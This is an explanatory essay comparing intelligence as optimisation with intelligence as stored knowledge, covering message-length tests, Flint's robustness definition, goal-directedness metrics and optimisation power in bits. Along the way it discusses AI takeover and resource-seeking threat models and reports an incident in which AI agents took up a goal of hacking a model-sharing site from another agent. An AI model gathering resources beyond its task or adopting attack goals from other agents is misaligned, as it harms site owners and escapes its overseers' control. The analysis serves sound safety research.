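# Intelligence as optimisation and intelligence as stored knowledge, and which of them predicts that an agent will keep acquiring resources

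## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Some writers define it as optimisation, the power to steer events toward preferred outcomes. Others define it as stored knowledge, and others as the ability to solve many kinds of problems. The choice of definition matters in forecasts. Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a highly intelligent system to keep acquiring resources such as money, energy and computing time, almost whatever its goal. Whether this is reasonable to expect of a particular system depends on which of these kinds of intelligence it has.

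This section uses five examples: a library, a complete table of chess endgames, a chess program that searches, natural selection and a person. The endgame table lists every position with only a few pieces left on the board and gives, for each one, the result of perfect play and a move that secures it. The chess program has no such list, so it generates possible moves, works through the replies and picks the move that leads to the best position it can find. This is mainly how IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In natural selection, inherited variations that help organisms leave descendants become common while others die out.

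Of the five, most people would call the person intelligent, hesitate over the chess program and say the library is not intelligent. The endgame table is harder to classify, because no grandmaster can outplay it in the positions it covers, yet it is only a list. Natural selection is also hard to classify, because it has produced eyes and wings without foresight.

If everybody left these things alone, only some of them would go on gathering resources. The library's collection grows because librarians order books, so without them it would stop growing. (A library that includes its director and budget is a different system and might well go on growing, so any claim about a system should state what the system includes.) The endgame table would stay as it is, and an ordinary chess program would finish its calculation, output a move and wait. A person would earn and save. Natural selection owns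 nothing, so strictly speaking it cannot gather anything, but the organisms it shapes have spread across the planet and take up food, water and light wherever they can get them.

So efficient optimisation and resource gathering don't always go together. In *Optimization*, one of a series of blog posts on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calls evolution "stupid by human standards" because it uses far more time and material than human engineers do. Yet evolution has filled the world with organisms that gather resources, while the much faster chess program gathers none.

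### Three families of definition

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compiled what they believed was the largest set of definitions in existence, with 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. Edwin Boring equated intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure, Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought it meant getting better over time. Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition could be objectively correct, but they find some more precise and more general than others. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) still describes the question of how to define intelligence as unresolved.

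Three families of definitions of intelligence matter most for predicting what a system will do with resources. Yudkowsky's is about steering the world toward preferred outcomes. If he believes that someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something of their preferences, he predicts that they will "steer reality into regions that are higher in [their] preference ordering". A reader objected that, on this view, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that he keeps the word "intelligence" for using time, computing hardware, senses and limbs efficiently.

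The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence in 1921 as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." The library and the endgame table fit the second half of this definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether it would also make a library or the internet intelligent, and they add the requirement that the knowledge can serve some purpose.

Legg and Hutter themselves define intelligence by breadth, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The endgame table would fare no better.

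The families overlap. In another 2008 post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky counts Legg and Hutter's wording among those closest to his own. But a system can rank high in one family and low in another, and this may be normal for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking AI on a single scale of intelligence, because they expect it to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

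### Agents, environments and policies

Legg and Hutter take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent is whatever chooses actions. Its environment is whatever receives those actions and sends back observations and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well things are going for the agent. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

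They illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

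A policy is a rule that uses everything that has happened so far to choose the agent's next action, or to assign a probability to each possible action. "Always guess 1" is a policy. With fair coins it is the best one, because one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. It earns 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for always guessing 0 or always guessing 2. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 does better. Under a more flexible policy, the agent would count the heads and change its guess if the coins appeared biased.

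Legg and Hutter leave open how an agent arrives at its actions. This is convenient for a general theory, but it hides differences in method that may matter later. A person, a search program and a long enough printed list of answers could all carry out the same policy, and nobody could distinguish them by their actions alone.

### Preferences, probabilities and bits

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page of an online research wiki, lists two key properties of an ordering: one of any two different items ranks higher, and the ranking is transitive, so if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C. An ordering can describe a process that doesn't want anything. For example, a biologist can rank organisms by how efficiently they replicate and describe natural selection as moving up that ranking. Sometimes no ordering fits. Yudkowsky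 mentions cases in which one version of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first, so the population goes round a loop instead of moving up a ranking.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, while an ordering only ranks them. Yudkowsky points out that judging choices under uncertainty requires these numbers. Suppose a woman prefers a house to a car and a car to a bicycle. Her ranking does not settle whether she should swap the car for a coin toss between the house and the bicycle, because different sets of numbers that fit the ranking give different answers. If the house has a utility of 10, the car 4 and the bicycle 0, the toss averages 5, so she should take it. If the car has a utility of 6 instead, she should keep the car.

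The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, however, because adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, would change none of her choices. For this reason Yudkowsky rejects measuring intelligence by the average utility an agent achieves. We could use that average to compare one agent with itself on different days, but not to compare two agents who want different things.

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. For the number of heads from two fair coins, it gives a quarter to zero, a half to one and a quarter to two. Crediting an agent with an outcome also requires a baseline, which is a distribution for what would have happened without the agent's efforts. Without a baseline, an observer could credit a thermostat with warming a room that would have been warm anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses as its baseline beliefs about the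 outcome if the agent does not act or takes some standard action.

Bits measure how far an outcome narrows the possibilities, and each bit halves them. Finding a single square on a chessboard takes six bits, because six halvings reduce 64 squares to one. When the possibilities are not equally likely, each bit halves their total probability instead of their number. Ten bits correspond to about one chance in a thousand, and twenty to about one in a million. Yudkowsky uses this scale to express how small a target an optimisation process can hit.

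### Resources, and what it means to keep acquiring them

A reader's comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defines a resource as something an agent can use for several goals, where using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. Money, energy and computing time all qualify. The commenter adds that whether something is a resource for an agent depends on the agent's ultimate goals.

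Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use the word "resource" more broadly. In their mathematical model, an agent divides a pool of resources among regions of the world, and what it holds determines which actions it can take there. They allow the pool to include technology, meaning both machines and techniques. Applying a technique does not use it up, so the commenter's definition would exclude it. The narrower sense is better for thinking about conflict. A system that takes over a power station leaves other people with less electricity, but it can learn how power stations work without reducing what anyone else knows.

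An agent keeps acquiring resources if it continues to gather them beyond what its present task needs. A chess program that takes an hour of processor time to play a game has only used a resource. It would be acquiring resources in the sense that worries people if it kept renting processors after winning, or secured ten thousand hours for a game that needed one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the phrase "seizing resources" more broadly, for any action that makes the agent's pool of resources grow. A builder who borrows a crane for a week has seized a resource in their sense.

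Gathering more resources than the present task requires is not necessarily greedy or foolish. People who save for retirement, for example, are providing for tasks they do not have yet.

The test is easy to apply when a task has an end, such as winning a particular game, but harder when the goal is open-ended. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on the website Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes a goal-driven chess robot that would seek more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, because these would help it play. No particular amount is clearly more than "play good chess" requires, so the test for such goals should probably be whether the agent's resource gathering ever levels off.

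### From a definition to a prediction

A definition can't be refuted, so anyone may call a thing intelligent because it holds a great deal of knowledge, even if that thing is a large library. This definition is harmless by itself, but combined with the belief that intelligent things tend to gather resources, it implies that the library will start gathering them, which is absurd. That belief comes from watching people, who hold knowledge, steer events and cope with unfamiliar situations all at once, so it doesn't show which of these properties leads them to gather resources.

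The same slip can produce false comfort. Someone who reserves the word "intelligent" for agents with broad abilities will say that Omohundro's robot, which can only play chess, is hardly intelligent, and may conclude that it won't try to take other people's money. Yudkowsky describes a worse case, in which dismissing an AI as mechanical and "not really intelligent" does not stop it from wiping out humanity.

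In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not she understands the chemistry. They therefore use "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever inner process produces it. This definition works well for a system whose capabilities are already known. It helps less with a new system that people have seen in only a few situations, because what the system does in the next one may depend on whether it searches for an answer or reads it off a list.

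Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the standard argument about AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the loss of control requires "general intelligence", while the claim about goals concerns "instrumental intelligence", roughly skill in reaching whatever goal one has. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow even if both are true. If the word keeps one meaning, Müller and Cannon say, at least one premise is false. Häggström (2021) defends the argument against them, but he also considers whether both premises concern the same notion.

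A definition can also make a prediction uninformative. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how improbable an outcome an agent can bring about. The economist Robin Hanson asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. If a measure of intelligence already counts an agent's wealth, then "more intelligent agents have more resources" is partly true by definition and is little help in predicting what any agent will do next. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) largely avoids this problem by separating raw power from intelligence, which he describes there as efficient optimisation across many domains.

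One remedy is to replace the word "intelligence" with the name of the specific property meant. The forum post *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"* tries this for fears of an AI takeover. It separates "knowing a lot of stuff" from the habit of trying repeatedly, finding new approaches and using whatever is available in unusual ways, and it attributes the danger to the habit. By this standard the endgame table raises no worry, since it contains complete information about its positions but never attempts anything. The chess program is a less clear case because it does try one line after another, but those lines consist only of chess moves, which can't get it a faster computer.

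## Deciding whether a system is optimising at all

A system can show every sign of optimisation without optimising anything itself. The endgame table, for example, holds perfect chess moves but does not try to achieve anything.

### Optimised objects and optimisers

Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which he estimates in *Optimization* to contain roughly 10^29 atoms. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle. Even if someone shuffled only the parts of the air conditioner, nearly every result would be a car without working air conditioning. The designer therefore hit a tiny target, but the finished car hits no targets of its own. It is an optimised object, meaning something that an optimisation process has shaped but that need not optimise anything itself.

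A chess endgame table, like a car, is a product of optimisation but does not itself optimise. A computer builds the table by working backwards from checkmate, and the optimising stops when the table is complete.

Optimised objects are still evidence that an optimiser existed. Yudkowsky argues that if explorers found alien cables in space that carried huge currents without resistance, they could infer an optimisation process behind the cables without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. But that process might be far away or have ended long ago.

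A system can be both an optimiser and the product of optimisation. Natural selection shaped the rabbit, and the rabbit finds food and dodges foxes. Deep Blue was a single piece of optimisation for its programmers, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Measuring Optimization Power*, while the program had to optimise each game afresh. So a system that people designed can still be an optimiser. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses this incident to answer the objection that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs to the human operator.

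### The message-length test

Yudkowsky's test for an optimiser is whether calling a system one shortens a full description of what it does. One description lists every event. Another states the system's goal and how powerful it is, then lists only what a reader could not have predicted from those. If the second description is shorter overall, there is some benefit in viewing the system as an optimiser. Yudkowsky also requires that no better description does without goals. A system that meets both conditions merits what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

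A coin that always lands heads fails the added condition. "The coin always wants to come up heads" predicts every toss, but so does "the coin always comes up heads", so the wanting adds nothing. An ordinary coin fails for a different reason. Suppose it is tossed 30 times, giving a jumbled sequence, and someone suggests that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Listing the tosses takes 30 bits. Describing what the mind wanted also takes 30 bits, because the description has to include the whole sequence, and saying that the mind exists takes a few more, so the explanation is longer than the list.

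According to Yudkowsky, it is useful to describe a system as having goals when we cannot predict how it will respond to interference step by step, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Deep Blue fits this description, because its human opponent can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. If it played a hundred games against club players, reporting the results to someone who thought wins, draws and losses equally likely would take about 158 bits. Someone who knew that Deep Blue plays to win, and that club players can't stop it, would need to hear only about the exceptions. Billiards is the opposite case, because predicting where the balls will stop normally means working through every collision.

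Whether a system counts as an optimiser therefore depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind able to model human brains as mechanisms might not need to treat people as optimisers. The AI researcher Daniel Filan objects that this kind of test breaks down for anyone who can compute a program's behaviour from its source code. The objection matters less for forecasting, because nobody predicts what a large AI system will do next month by tracing its calculations by hand.

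Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by the output it gives for each input and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other. They illustrate this with the paths of an object moving around a small grid. The result is a subjective probability, because it depends partly on how plausible each description seemed before the observations.

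An impressive result can be evidence that no optimiser is present. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines knowing in advance that any optimiser present would be strong enough to hit a target that chance would hit once in 2^100 tries. A result that chance would match once in 1,024 tries would then be evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better.

Robin Hanson's more basic worry was that, unless we limit which preferences are plausible, we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preference. For example, we could say that a man who walks into a lamp post wanted to do so. Yudkowsky replied that a belief about preferences has to make predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. "He wanted whatever he did" fits every outcome, so it can't shorten a message describing what happened. It also helps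 that most things worth calling optimisers keep their preferences for longer than we watch them, and that things of one kind, such as people, often want similar things, as the discussion under *Optimization* brings out.

This is a good answer for people and animals. It is weaker for a new kind of AI, because we judge what an intelligent being would plausibly want by what we want ourselves, and we need some reason to think that judgement applies to the AI.

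### Recovery after a disturbance

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimising system that does not require the system to have a mind or wants. Such a system tends to move from any of a broad range of starting states, its "basin of attraction", into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. This robustness to disturbance is Flint's criterion, whereas Yudkowsky's is how improbable the result is. Flint's system includes everything involved, so on a building site it includes the bricks as well as the builders.

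One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program continues from the new number and reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed its data like this while it was running.

A ball in a valley also meets the definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a push only delays it. But it can overcome very few kinds of disturbance. A low wall across the slope would stop it, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, based on the number and size of the disturbances a system can overcome.

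A thermostat, together with its heater and the room, restores the temperature after someone opens a window, as long as the heater is strong enough. It also has a property that Flint calls retargetability, which means that a small change, such as turning the dial, gives it a new target that it reaches just as well. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley lacks this property, because changing where it settles would require reshaping the valley.

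A tree grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and keeps doing so after losing a branch. Many trees even sprout again from the stump. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, because the DNA in each cell can do nothing without the cell, and the cell needs the tree to bring it water and energy. Flint thought that no machine that existed in 2020 could gather and use resources as flexibly as a tree in so many different surroundings. Yet a tree has no plan, and its growth levels off. So a system can count as optimising, and gather resources well, without gathering ever more of them.

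A hard disk fails the test for most purposes. It keeps whatever pattern someone writes to it, and if a strong magnet scrambles that pattern, the disk does not restore it. Disks can use check data to reconstruct a few damaged bits, but this only makes them slightly better stores.

Whether a system meets the definition can depend on how one counts its states. A metal bar that is hot at one end will settle to an even temperature from almost any starting pattern, so it seems to be an optimising system. Flint faced a similar problem with the universe as a whole, which is becoming more disordered. He answered that disordered states make up nearly all the possible states, so the target is not small. The same answer rules out the bar if we count arrangements of its atoms, but not if we count patterns of temperature.

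Flint's wording can also exclude systems that seem to be optimising. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step has no intermediate guess to disturb. An AI whose only goal was to keep a chess set in its present position would start inside its target, so it would have no larger basin to leave.

### The bottle cap

Many definitions of optimisation, as Filan sums them up in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, count a system as optimising for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or were randomly scrambled. His best-known counterexample is the cap on a bottle of water. The cap keeps in water that would probably evaporate or spill without it, so it would count as optimising for water in the bottle. But the cap is a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay there.

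The message-length test and Flint's definition both correctly class the bottle cap as not an optimiser. The cap fails the message-length test because a description of its shape and stiffness predicts everything it does. It fails Flint's definition because it only keeps water where it already is and cannot bring back any that escapes. Filan was uneasy about relying on simplicity, however, because a clumsy optimiser should still count as one even if it goes wrong in complicated ways that are all predictable from its source code.

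He therefore added a second case, his liver, which has no simple description. Without it he could not work, and his bank balance would fall. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him richer. Yet it would be odd to say that a liver optimises for income, when it breaks down waste products and makes proteins. One could reply that it affects his income only through his health, so it is better to call it an optimiser of health. That seems right, but to see it we have to know how the liver produces its effects, not just how large they are. Flint's reply was to reject the question, as he would reject the question of whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting. This is less helpful to someone who has to decide about one component, such as an AI model inside a company's software.

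The same comparison can also miss real optimisers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which a person decides to do something that a hidden mechanism would have made her do anyway, and Filan adapted them to optimisation. Suppose a robot keeps a room tidy while a second robot waits to take over if it stops. The room would be just as tidy without the first robot, so the comparison doesn't count it as an optimiser, even though it does all the tidying.

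Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Ideally, people could apply it by reading the code, because one purpose of such a definition is to avoid having to run dangerous systems to find out what they do. When he later revisited the bottle cap example, he knew of no definition that achieved this. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the related argument that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because "agency" then just means that behaviour.

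Behavioural tests can still work better than the bottle cap example suggests, provided the tester varies the circumstances. A superintelligent bottle cap with arms and tools, whose one aim was to stay on its bottle, would behave exactly like an ordinary cap on a quiet shelf. The difference would appear when somebody tried to unscrew it. A long record of ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that a system is not an optimiser.

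### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski thinks that the word "optimiser" covers two different things, selection and control. A selection process tries many candidates, scores each and keeps the best, so failures along the way do not matter. Software that tests thousands of designs and outputs one is doing selection. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but can't fly the route again, so every correction matters.

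Demski classes natural selection as selection rather than control, since it tries enormous numbers of variants and keeps those that survive. The fit is imperfect because evolution has no final output, it can't return to an earlier point and start again, and what it can try next depends on what is already alive. Demski grants that in some of these respects it looks more like control.

Measuring how strongly a system optimises requires a baseline, and the distinction affects how easy that baseline is to choose. For a selection process, we can compare the winning candidate with one drawn at random from the same pool. A missile flies only one path, so the observer has to decide what it might have done instead, and reasonable observers may disagree.

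Demski also arranges some examples roughly by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down anywhere inside it. A missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, though Demski suspects it calculates its course from formulas rather than by comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller because it has only one chance to play each game well, but it chooses its moves by selecting among many possible lines.

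Some researchers reserve "optimiser" for systems that search internally, as the chess program does. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like before that stage, and that one more like a plant could powerfully pursue the wrong thing without planning to. This gives forecasters a good reason to consider more than whether a system searches, a question that a later section discusses.

Selection and control can also occur inside each other. The chess program selects moves using its model of the board in order to control the real game, so its search can only be as good as the model. In training, a selection process produces a neural network that may then act as a controller. We cannot infer what kind of network training produced from how powerful the selection was. The network could be as inert as a Corolla, react like a thermostat or search like a chess program. Demski remains somewhat confused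 about the distinction, and suspects that it may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

### Measures of goal-directedness

If optimisation comes in degrees, we should be able to measure it. *Math for AI safety* says that we still lack precise definitions of "goal" and "belief", but people can already measure an AI's time horizon, which is the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. This measures what a system can do on its own without settling what a goal is. Several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness itself.

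MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They treat a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory gives each move a probability of one half, so their score, the average log probability of the mouse's moves, is ln 0.5, or −0.69. An observer who assumes the mouse seeks cheese but errs 20% of the time scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that never erred would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so would a mouse that always avoided the cheese, because its behaviour is equally predictable.

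Hanson's worry applies here too, because an observer can always invent a utility function that perfectly fits a fixed pattern of actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over things other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs.

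They tried the measure on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent had to reach a corner while wind pushed it toward a cliff. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and tested agents that played perfectly. The score for the true goal fell as the task became easier, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of aiming. But the score stayed high when their algorithm could choose which goal to attribute, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming only for those.

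A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal, since the observer may have measured the wrong thing. The score also depends on the situations a system happens to meet, so two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether this mouse counts as collecting black holes depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They also ask whether the original mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance*, a study in two parts, takes a similar view. The first part (2024)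 defends studying thermostats "as if" they were agents, even if they are not, and the second (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

A score that depends on a model can still predict well, as weather forecasts do. Uncertainty about exactly what the mouse wants is a more serious problem for predicting whether it will keep acquiring resources. A mouse that wants one particular piece of cheese behaves the same as a mouse that wants cheese in general until that piece is eaten. Then the first mouse will stop, while the second may start hoarding.

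Another difficulty is that a weak system may fail at a goal it is pursuing as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model with what its own abilities should have allowed:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, a model's abilities should let it build one of 18 cm, and it actually builds one of 17 cm. Its score is two-thirds, because it gained 2 cm of the expected 3 cm over random choices. The researchers estimated abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In one test, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it could measure as often as it liked with an inaccurate ruler. In another, it had to divide blocks into two towers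 of nearly equal height.

Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. All eight are long out of date, so the method matters more now than the scores. The method tests only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score might have been pursuing brevity quite efficiently if its training rewarded short answers.

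Errors can also show whether a system is pursuing a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides an AI's errors into bias, such as choosing the same wrong answer each time, and variance, such as giving inconsistent answers. Errors from bias look like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, while errors from variance look more like industrial accidents. In one artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. Consistency alone does not prove that a system has a goal. A calculator that always adds one too many fails the message-length test for the same reason as the coin that always lands heads.

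In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, and also looked inside it. They had the model find its way through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares with varying numbers of walls. It chose worse moves in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not merely favouring certain directions.

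The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map got roughly 70% of the squares right. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were the best available moves on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, which behaviour alone could not have shown. It is less certain that the model uses this map to choose its moves, because altering the internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once.

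Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who saw only the runs without a door might conclude that the model gathers useful things in case it needs them later, but it may just have a habit of moving toward keys.

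## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure puts a number on how unlikely a system's success would have been if nothing had been optimising. It takes five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes.
2. Choose a baseline, which gives each outcome the probability it would have without any optimisation.
3. Rank the outcomes by the system's preference ordering.
4. Add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved.
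5. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. The result is the system's optimisation power in bits.

As a formula, with x for the outcome achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches, which allow 1,024 settings, and runs in only 4 of them. A robot sets the switches and the machine runs. If the baseline makes every setting equally likely, the probability of a working setting is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the robot scores 8 bits. If the switches instead have springs that push them into one of the 4 working settings half the time without the robot, the probability is 1/2, and the same success scores 1 bit.

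Without step 4, any improbable event would score highly. Every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had about one chance in 10^68. But to someone who doesn't care about the order, all orders are equally good, so their total probability is 1 and the shuffle scores zero.

Scores for independent tasks add up because their probabilities multiply. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a machine that always leaves an eight-state puzzle in its best state, scoring 3 bits each time. Two solutions score 6 bits, although the machine is no better at the puzzle. A score therefore needs a stated number of attempts or period of time. The reader suggests averaging over what the optimiser can be expected to achieve, which also stops one lucky run from counting for too much. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise averages over an action's possible outcomes. If an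 action has an even chance of leading to the best of eight equally likely outcomes (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit), its expected optimisation power is 2 bits.

Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can calculate exact scores for most real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. One such method would be to repeatedly run a baseline program that acts at random. If the baseline does as well as the tested system in 40 runs out of 10,000, the system scores about 8 bits. But 10,000 runs can't measure much more than 13 bits, because a success much rarer than 1 in 10,000 will probably never come up.

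### Choosing the baseline, the ranking and the outcomes

The baseline is the hardest choice, because an observer often already believes that the system is optimising. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is nearly sure they will arrive. A driver who turned at random would hardly ever get there, so the drive scores many bits against that baseline but almost none against Yudkowsky's real expectations. Demski objects that an observer has to forget what the friend is trying to do, while remembering everything else, to construct the random driver. The observer can only do this after identifying the friend as an agent, so the measure is better for assessing an optimiser than for finding one.

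The baseline also has to reflect the agent's surroundings. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thinks that working out the right baseline is "the entire problem", which is only a slight exaggeration. For an AI system, a sensible baseline might be a much simpler program with the same tools, accounts and time, so that the score reflects what the AI does with them rather than what the tools make easy.

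People often use their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky remarked that a solution that is obvious to a human seems probable, so finding it doesn't look like much of an achievement, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress, since a program could do far better than chance and still seem "dumber than a village idiot".

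Another problem is that ranking outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, says that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Readers replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. Suppose solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation then secures 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is correct, but it confirms that a large score need not mean a large effect. A small score can also accompany a large effect. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. It is equally likely to be in either position, so setting it correctly scores 1 bit.

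An ambitious goal can even lower a system's score. Armstrong compares a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical system that wants to do so in the Andromeda galaxy. If the modest system writes its sonnet, it achieves its best outcome and gets the highest possible score. The ambitious system, which has more use for resources such as a spacecraft, fails to reach Andromeda and scores lower, although Armstrong thinks it is plausibly more dangerous.

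The list of outcomes can also distort the score. In an example Armstrong credits to another reader, Tim Tyler, an agent has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits and every number is equally likely, this scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66, although printing 0 is no harder. The score doubles because all the numbers are treated as equally likely. If the baseline were a printer that nearly always produced short numbers, the extra digits would barely affect the score. Someone who adds outcomes to the list should therefore ask whether they could really have happened.

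Armstrong also noticed that a complete description of an outcome includes the system itself. The baseline covers worlds without the system, so none of them exactly matches the world the system brought about. The observer therefore has to describe outcomes in terms that leave the system out, such as "the machine runs". Such a description is easy to find when the system is a robot setting switches, but much harder when the system changes most of the world around it.

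### Ten million identical bits

A reader named Toby tested the measure on two tasks. One is to output 10 million bits such that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other is to output 10 million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing a song takes much more work than writing the few lines of code that print ten million zeros.

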